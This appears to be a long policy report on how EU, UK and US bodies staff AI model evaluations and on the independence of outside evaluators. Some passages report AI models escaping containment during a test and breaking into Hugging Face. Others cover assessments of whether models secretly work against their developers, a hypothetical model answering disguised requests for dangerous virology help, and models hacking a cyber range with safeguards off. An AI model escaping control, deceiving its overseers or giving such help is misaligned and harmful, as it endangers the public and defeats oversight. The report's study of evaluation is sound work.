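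These employees do carry out tests. In July 2025, the Office and two other members of an international network of AI safety institutes ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The models worked as agents in these tests, which are harder to run than a list of questions. etailment reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and has discussed them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

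The Office can get further help from other EU bodies. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is comparing models from the United States, Europe and China. It runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a Politico report. The weights of these models are public, so the centre didn't need to negotiate special access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese models and has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two bodies have also been told to build a joint platform for testing AI.

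In July 2026, the Commission invited applications for about 40 more jobs in the Office, which it expects to fill during 2027 if the budget allows. The successful applicants will be "contract agents", who are Commission employees on temporary contracts, not outside contractors. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they will work mainly in the units for safety and for compliance.

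Not all of the recruits will test models, because the call also covers lawyers, paralegals and people who organise investigations. If half are technical specialists and they all join the safety unit, the unit would grow from about 40 people to about 60. Their tasks may include developing tests, running evaluations and investigating possible breaches of the Act. The call seeks specialists in weapons risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, which are also the subjects of the tender's first four lots.

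The Commission is therefore buying much of the expertise it is also trying to build. The timing gives it a reason to do both, although this could be wasteful. The contractors started in early 2026, a year before the first of these employees are likely to arrive. New staff could learn how the tests work from the people who wrote them, take them over, and maintain them after the contracts end. The Dutch government made a similar transition with its road contracts.

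The employment terms make this harder. Applicants must know two EU languages and pass the Commission's standard recruitment tests. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of no more than six. An engineer who arrives in January 2027 and leaves after a year would be gone before Technopolis finishes its work, and the contractor would then know the tests better than anyone left at the Office. The Office could reduce this risk by offering longer first contracts to the few people who supervise the contractors.

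Some governments want the Office to do even more with its own staff. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Covering five companies with teams as large as those the Federal Reserve had for big banks would take about twice as many people as the Office's whole safety unit employs.

### From an alert to a decision

Suppose Northgate has been selling N5 in the EU since January. In March, a virologist on the scientific panel of outside experts notices that, since a recent update, N5 gives detailed advice about a dangerous virus to anyone who claims to work on vaccines. The panel reviews the evidence and starts the case by sending the Office a qualified alert, without the Office having asked for one.

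The Office's engineers repeat the virologist's questions and get similar answers. They invite Northgate to a structured dialogue, where the company explains that it tested N5 thoroughly before release but didn't repeat the tests after the update. The Office could now accept a promise to fix the problem, but it decides that it needs to know how serious it is, and consults the AI Board.

The Commission then orders Northgate to provide access within ten days to the versions from before and after the update and to a version without safeguards, with enough capacity for 20,000 answers a day. It also forbids Northgate to record the questions. Lawyers can draft most of this order, but only someone who has run such tests would think to ask for the version from before the update.

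Next, the Commission appoints two outside experts, an evaluation firm from its list and another virologist from the panel. The regulation does not bar it from choosing the person who raised the alarm, but someone who already believes that N5 is dangerous is a poor choice to judge the results.

Northgate objects to the firm because it worked for one of Northgate's competitors seven months earlier. The Commission has to take that contract into account. It keeps the firm, because few others could do the work in time, but limits it to running the tests. The virologist and the Office's staff will mark the answers.

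The firm uses questions that the FAR.AI consortium wrote for the Commission. It also sends both public versions of N5 the same 50 disguised requests for dangerous help. The older version answers 4 of them and the updated one answers 31. The virologist finds that 6 of the 31 answers contain mistakes that would make them useless, which leaves 25, or half of the 50 requests. With 50 requests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The Office's engineers rerun a sample of the tests to check that the firm set up both versions the same way.

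The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their models. Northgate hasn't automatically broken it just because N5 will help, so the Office's lawyers have to argue that the company should have tested the update before releasing it. The Commission opens formal proceedings and sends Northgate its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

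Northgate now brings in its own outside technical experts, who read the confidential test results and argue that 50 requests are too few. The Office's statistician answers that even at the low end of the margin of error, the updated version helps 36 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the older one. Northgate's experts can't see the panel's internal documents, so they don't know whether any members disagreed with the alert.

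Finally, the Commission orders Northgate to repair the safeguard and test future updates, and fines it for the breach. If Northgate has a worldwide turnover of €4 billion, the fine can't exceed €120 million. The virologists, the consortium and the evaluation firm supplied most of the evidence, but none of them votes on the decision. Northgate can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice, where the Commission's own officials will have to defend the test.

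This takes months, and N5 stays on sale in the meantime. If the danger had looked urgent in March, the Commission could have ordered temporary measures before opening proceedings, as long as it had initial evidence of a breach. It would have had to rely largely on the panel's alert and its own engineers, because there would have been no outside evaluation yet.

### Evaluations so far

The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. Its first big case concerns the models that broke out of containment, and the Office began it with requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of the new rules. The delay isn't surprising, because the powers were only four months old and, in a compliance case, the Office has to request information before it can evaluate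 a model.

An evaluation could also be under way without the public knowing. The Commission has to notify the company and consult the AI Board, but it doesn't have to announce that an evaluation has begun, who is carrying it out or what they found.

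## How do the British and American institutes combine their own staff with outsiders?

Unlike the EU AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, cannot order a company to open its models to testers, because they are testing institutes and not regulators. They have tested unreleased models with the companies' agreement, and access was still voluntary in both countries in early December 2026.

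The British government announced AI security plans in October that included changes to the law (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). A month later, a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of any legal power to access models as one of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by the institute (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*), which they can decline.

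The committee wants a separate regulator that could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims and could delay or ban a release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable. The institute would then play much the same role as the separate bodies of scientists that support some nuclear regulators. The new regulator would still need enough expertise to know what evidence to request from the institute and to judge what it receives.

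In the United States, early access to new models remains voluntary under the executive order of June 2026. That month, the House science committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### How the British institute built its staff

The British government could hardly have tested a frontier model by itself in early 2023. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of its Frontier AI Taskforce that June, the responsible department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. The British institute grew out of this taskforce.

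The taskforce recruited quickly and relied on partners in the meantime. Its first progress report, in September 2023, named several. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, specialised in testing whether models could act dangerously on their own. Trail of Bits, a security firm, advised on how AI might help hackers. The Collective Intelligence Project lent specialists to design tests of AI's effects on society.

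By August 2025 the British institute had about 90 technical staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spreads this over three years, the institute's annual budget will rise by about two-thirds. This money and its relatively high salaries allow the institute to hire people whom most public bodies would have to bring in from outside.

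The AI Security Institute still uses outsiders, mostly before it gets access to a model. In its account of its early tests, the institute says it plans each test and drafts the report in advance, so that staff can start testing as soon as a company grants access. Outside advisers comment on these plans. Subject experts write the marking guides, and human experts score some answers so that staff can adjust the automatic markers to match the experts' scores. Once testing starts, the institute shares information only with named groups of staff and gives each company and each test a code name.

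This order of work lets a virologist improve a test in March without knowing which company's model it will be used on in June. The institute therefore has to trust the virologist with the test questions, but not with a company's secrets.

The institute also wrote its own software for running tests, called Inspect, which anyone can use for free, so outside researchers can write tests that work on the institute's computers. The EU, by contrast, is paying a contractor to build a common system for its tests.

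The institute also awards grants. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Grants are a poor way to get a test done by a deadline, because researchers largely choose their own methods and timetable, but the research can produce methods that the institute later uses. The institute also buys advice, such as the £64,000 review of how it assesses risk. The review cost about a thousandth of the institute's annual budget, so it was a check on the staff's work, not a substitute for it.

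### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does secret commercial research.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small company with weak defences. Zero Energy is much better defended, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. It keeps the office, management and research systems in separate groups, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and reserves one computer for the administrator's work.

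Each model started on a computer with network access but no password. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research system, and nobody told it how. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) report the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
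|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. The sample is small, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate were below 78 per cent, it would have had under a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

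The models had several advantages. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to intruders. A Windows feature that protects passwords was also off because it didn't work well on simulated computers. The software lacked security updates from September onwards.

The models also started with more access than the institute intended. Because of a mistake in the router's settings, they could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers that face outwards. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence of whether they can get in. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

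The lack of defenders in Zero Energy may matter even more. In September, Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but that the two were almost level at evasion, with success rates of 52 and 51 per cent. Zero Energy measured the skills that had improved but left out defenders, against whom the newer model may have had little extra advantage.

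However, the institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The test probably understates what the models could do on this network, but it may overstate how easily they could steal from a company whose security staff are watching.

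### What the test shows about a strong public team

Irregular also concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Within three months, the institute saw the same model defeat a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular may still have been right, because the targets, tools and time limits differed, and Zero Energy had the router mistake. But the different results show why a government might want more than one team and more than one kind of test.

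The institute's test also made the models easier to tell apart. On Zero Energy, the older model failed every time and the newer ones always succeeded. On Irregular's individual tasks, the older model had scored 94 per cent for network attacks and 85 per cent for finding vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent for both, so those tasks couldn't measure any further improvement.

But the institute needed five months to design, build and secure the range, and the models solved it the first time anyone used it. The institute had expected no public model to complete it in 2026, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Experienced staff can build a better test and still misjudge how long it will be useful. Every run by the two newest models succeeded, so the range can now distinguish a better model only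 by its speed or cost, and the designers have to start again.

Most of the cost of such a test is for people. If typical runs cost about as much as the medians, the 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000 in model use. Suppose five specialists spent the five months on the range at £10,000 a month each. Their work would cost £250,000, nearly 50 times as much. A public body with money only for computing could repeat Zero Energy but couldn't build the next range.

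### Who built and checked the network

Help Net Security reports that the institute built the range with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a public body, helped to review the range's security design. It doesn't give SpecterOps's fee. The institute ran the evaluation and published the findings.

This is a sensible division. A security company sees many real corporate networks, so it knows how administrators set them up and where they tend to make mistakes. The institute's staff know how to give an AI model suitable tools and interpret its attempts, and few people have much experience of both kinds of work.

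However, three expert organisations worked on Zero Energy and the router mistake still got through. Diario TI reports that the institute's own review missed it. It also says, citing another outlet's summary, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. The mistake let the models start from a place the design was supposed to keep closed, so this wouldn't mean they saw something in the design that the NCSC had overlooked. A review of plans can't find a router set up differently from the plans. The institute could have asked a separate team to attack the finished network for a few days before the first model did.

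SpecterOps also does business with OpenAI, whose models were the only ones in the published results. It joined an OpenAI programme for trusted security companies in June 2026. On 5 November, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had also joined OpenAI's partner network, to use OpenAI's hacking tools in security tests for its own customers. The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release.

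Nothing suggests that this affected the range. It's also unclear which result a partner of OpenAI would have wanted, since a model that breaks into a hardened network is both a danger and an impressive product. But SpecterOps also sells cyber ranges for AI models, so it benefits when governments and companies believe they need harder ones. The institute can limit such influence because its own staff run the models and read the records of what they did. If it had bought a finished range and a finished report, it would have had to accept much more without checking it.

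After the test, the NCSC also worked out what the result meant for everyone else. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, warned that the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks unaided, given the security practices the centre often sees. He expected openly available models to have similar skills during 2027 and advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. The institute knows what the models did on one small network, but to judge the risk, ministers also need the NCSC's knowledge of how that network compares with the ones British companies use.

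### CAISI's small budget and many agreements

The American centre, CAISI, has more agreements with developers than one would expect from its budget. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. They cover joint research and tests before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Developers often give it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, which many outside evaluators don't get.

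By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. If it did all of them after signing its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. But an evaluation could be anything from a few days of automated questions to a long study with experts from several departments, so the total is a poor measure of how much the centre can do.

AP calls the centre "tiny" but doesn't say how many staff it has. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for at most about 40 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. The centre may also get help from its parent agency, NIST, or from other departments, in which case it has more resources than its budget shows.

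Chris Fall, who had announced the May agreements, resigned as the centre's director in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October the White House was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to work under the president's science and cybersecurity advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

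The move could bring the centre more influence and money, as some of its supporters hope. But the centre is so small that three senior people may be a large share of the staff who can judge the quality of contractors' reports. If those three spend their time on White House business, the centre could become worse at overseeing contractors' work, even if it keeps all its contracts.

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Without published reports, people outside government can't see how thorough the 40 evaluations were, how much of the work outsiders did, or whether anyone checked it. The British institute discloses more, including its router mistake.

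### SecureBio and Scale AI

When SecureBio announced its EU work in February 2026, it confirmed that CAISI, the American institute, had earlier awarded it a contract for evaluations of biological threats, but it did not disclose the contract's value, dates or results.

The European work includes fitting SecureBio's existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's system, writing new tests and comparing models with human experts. A ready-made test saves time and lets governments compare their findings, but it may also lead them to repeat each other's mistakes. If a SecureBio test makes harmless advice look dangerous, American and European officials who both use it could reach the same wrong conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. One side should therefore have its own staff or another supplier write at least some of its biology tests. CAISI has advertised for a biology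 specialist who could do this.

In February 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, authorised Scale AI as the first private evaluator to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale prepares training data for AI developers. The two would jointly develop tests of mathematics, reasoning and programming. Developers could have Scale test their models once and then decide whether to share the results with governments' AI safety institutes.

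Under that last condition, each developer could decide whether officials saw its results, even though the government had helped to write the tests. Scale's position was therefore close to that of a company-hired evaluator. The developer's control over results matters little for a mathematics test, which can help a small developer that would otherwise have no contact with the government. It would be a serious weakness in a test for dangerous abilities, because a developer with a worrying result would have the most reason to keep it private.

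Scale, which had an obvious interest in the matter, argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own testing systems and still couldn't meet the demand. The British institute had by then built its own system and released it for free, although one institute still can't test every small company's model.

In June 2025, four months after the announcement, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14.3 billion, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Meta develops frontier models, so any later tests by Scale would have come from a company nearly half owned by a competitor of the developers it was testing. Those developers would have had good reason to withhold unreleased models from it. News Ghana's account of CAISI's May 2026 announcement covers CAISI's agreements with developers and the help it gets from other agencies but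 doesn't mention Scale, which is only weak evidence that the arrangement had lapsed.

A public body can't prevent a supplier from changing owners, but it can reserve the right in the contract to end the work if an AI developer buys a stake. It can also keep the tests and records so that someone else can take over. CAISI helped design Scale's tests, which would have made such a handover easier if its own staff understood the tests well enough to run them.

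### Which tasks stay inside

The two institutes divide their work in broadly similar ways, as far as published accounts show.

| Part of the work | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Own staff, with subject experts and sometimes a firm such as SpecterOps | Own staff and other agencies, with SecureBio for some biology tests |
| Testing unreleased models | Mainly own staff | Own staff, sometimes with experts from other agencies |
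| Knowledge of real threats | The NCSC, for cyberattacks | Defence, energy, health and security agencies |
| Explaining the results | Published reports, with separate advice from the NCSC | Briefings within government, and little to the public since the centre stopped publishing |

Both institutes tend to have their own staff work with the model and ask outsiders for help with the subject matter. This suits the developers, who have agreed to show their unreleased models to a government but may not want a private firm's staff to see them.

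The two institutes differ most in what they could fall back on if they lost outside help. Without SpecterOps, the British institute would lose some knowledge of real networks, but it would still have a large team and could try to hire the missing specialists. The American centre has about one-eighth of the British institute's funding and depends more on other parts of government that are willing to help.

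### Borrowing experts from other public bodies

Most of that help comes through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI convenes the group, whose members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health when the government set it up in November 2024. These experts can take part in CAISI's evaluations, so CAISI doesn't need to employ a nuclear scientist to check whether a model's answer about a weapon is right.

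Borrowing an expert this way avoids some of the problems with private contractors. The expert's employer doesn't need AI companies as clients. The institute can start work without a tender, and many of the experts already have security clearance. They may also know secret information needed for a useful test. The AI Security Institute notes that a detailed threat model often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and their methods. A private firm could obtain a clearance, but it would still have to get that information from an intelligence agency.

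It can also be hard to tell public work from private work. Private companies and universities run nearly all of the US Energy Department's national laboratories under contract, so a "government" nuclear scientist may be a contractor's employee. The Defense Department hired Scale AI in 2024 to work out how to test the department's language models, FedScoop reports. An institute that borrows the department's test may therefore be relying on a private firm it neither chose nor supervised, so it should first ask who wrote the test.

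Public bodies also have their own interests. If a model finds a flaw in software that a foreign government uses, a testing institute would normally want the software's maker to repair it, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. A defence department that wants to buy a model may be reluctant to hear that it is unsafe. A declaration of financial interests wouldn't reveal these conflicts, because officials can favour one finding over another without a bribe or a job offer.

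Borrowing experts from other agencies also doesn't make an assessment independent of the government. If the White House wanted to suppress a finding, it could pressure the Energy Department as easily as CAISI. A private firm with a right to publish might be harder to silence, unless it wanted more government work.

Help from another country's institute would be more independent in this respect, because neither government could change a joint finding without the other knowing. The British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and Burnham has now offered the British institute's expertise to other governments. Such an arrangement lets a small institute use a large one's staff, if the developer agrees and the two governments trust each other with the findings.

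The most ordinary difficulty with borrowing experts is that they already have jobs. The NCSC helped with Zero Energy over a period of months, and the institute could plan that work. But when a new model is unusually good at hacking, the NCSC also has to warn companies and respond to attacks, and the institute may want the same engineers that week. In late 2026 hackers used AI in attacks on a British government department, the Canadian government and the European Commission. A private contractor might be just as busy, but the institute could pay it in advance to keep some people free. With another public body, the institute would need a written agreement on how many days of the engineers' time it can have and who gets them in an emergency.

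## Can evaluators be independent if they also work for AI companies?

A contractor that reserves staff for a public body may spend the rest of the year working for the companies whose models it tests. Few organisations can assess frontier models, so companies and public bodies often use the same ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) among the outside testers of such models. SecureBio also writes tests for the European Commission and has had a contract with the American centre. A regulator that refused to hire anyone with ties to an AI company would have very few candidates.

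### How ties can bias a finding

Suppose the regulator hires an evaluator called Calder to test Northgate's N5. If Northgate also pays Calder to advise its security team, Calder may worry that a harsh report would lose it that work. If Calder instead works for Northgate's main competitor, it could be biased towards a harsh report.

The consultancy Accenture has business ties to an AI company whose safeguards it was chosen to test. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff from Accenture's AI business would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards, and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, according to CNBC (2026). NPR reports that Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies.

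An investment creates a longer-lasting tie. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's new assessors. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The talks ended without a deal, and Goodfire's managers preferred to sell its technology to several developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. That is a small share of a company valued at $1.25 billion the following February, so the prospect of selling to OpenAI seems the stronger influence on Goodfire.

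Some evaluators take no money from AI companies but still depend on them for access, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in financial accounts. METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and getting free computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her much the same: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

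Individual staff can also have conflicts of interest. An engineer at Calder who hopes for a job at Northgate, perhaps at several times the salary, may not want to embarrass a potential employer. An evaluator may also have to judge its own earlier work. Apollo Research, for example, has worked with OpenAI on testing the company's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, and now assesses whether OpenAI's models deceive.

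Donors can bias evaluators in the opposite direction. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. People who donate because they fear AI may be more willing to fund an evaluator that finds dangers than one that keeps finding none.

These ties can affect an assessment even if nobody falsifies anything. In the virology test, N5 scored 56, below the regulator's threshold of 60, because two virologists rejected 12 of its answers. If they had been more lenient and accepted six of those, N5 would have scored 62. Evaluators make similar judgements when they choose which dangers to test, how long to spend on elicitation and which result to put in the summary.

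### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called its standards "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), but they create no legal duties.

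Under the accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins, and to have an internal team test whether the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will also test it, and a committee of the company's board will receive both sets of findings. The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

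In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for the board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the report arrived two years later.

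The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is fair, because the accord would let Northgate have its safeguards tested by a firm that designed them.

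Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors would report to company boards, while government officials could verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The American centre has few people to spare for such checks.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and an outside researcher investigated. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief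 executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", which is more than the accord requires.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, and some of the assessors have published their terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
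|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks; unpaid; may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
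| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and to records of the models' reasoning. OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace, and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

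Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce can say publicly whether these removals affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. Apollo has similar terms. According to a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

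The limit on internal models is more serious, because an unsafe model can do damage long before its release. If Transluce found a problem in an internal model, the board committee would learn about it but not the public.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that would not help anyone attack the system.

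Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers complained that the agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

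All four count as company-hired evaluators, even the unpaid ones, but their reports may still be very useful. A regulator could treat the reports as leads and use its legal powers to demand whatever OpenAI had declined to show the evaluators.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

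The three dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with evaluators, and Korbak has said talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI rejected that description and said it was completing contracts with more outside assessors.

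Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outsiders see its most sensitive systems needs confidentiality rules, but a researcher might break one while trying in good faith to help an evaluator. Whether that justifies dismissal depends on what the researcher shared and what the rule allowed.

Still, the dismissals could affect evaluations whatever the reason for them. Evaluators learn a great deal from employees who mention a test that went badly or a document nobody thought to provide. If employees believe such a conversation could get them fired, they will keep to approved topics, and even an honest evaluator will write a more favourable report than the facts justify. A regulator could reduce this problem by interviewing employees itself and protecting those who speak to its experts.

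### Rules for evaluators in California and the EU

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that employ evaluators to check AI companies. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both laws.

A registry helps buyers find auditors and makes it harder for an auditor with a bad record to start again under another name. It doesn't make auditors independent, since one that gets all its income from Northgate could still register. The standards matter more for independence, especially if they cover who selects the auditor and what it may publish.

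Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether the state should require the most advanced developers to have evaluators working inside them, and whether it should define an adequate audit. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements would stop companies from commissioning tests just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Both could be right if the law requires an audit but lets the company decide how thorough it should be.

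The EU's AI Office scheduled an online workshop for 15 July 2026 on the qualifications and independence of evaluators whom AI companies hire under the EU's code of practice. According to the European Commission, the Office sought participants who had carried out high-quality evaluations or published prominent work on the subject. This was a reasonable way to get informed advice, but many people with that experience work for organisations whose business the rules would affect. The workshop did not cover experts the Commission itself appoints, who have separate independence criteria.

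The scoring system the Office is developing for these evaluators would work better than a pass mark because there are few of them. Under the code of practice, a company may go without an outside evaluator if it searches properly and finds nobody adequately qualified. If the Office set a pass mark that only two organisations could meet, and both were busy, the stricter rule would lead to fewer outside evaluations.

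### Experiments on auditors and experts

There is little direct evidence on how much ties to AI companies change evaluators' findings. The best evidence on auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many factories there must have a private auditor measure their pollution each year, and they traditionally chose and paid the auditor themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new system for two years. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund at a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers then repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings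 were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report that a factory met a limit when it didn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

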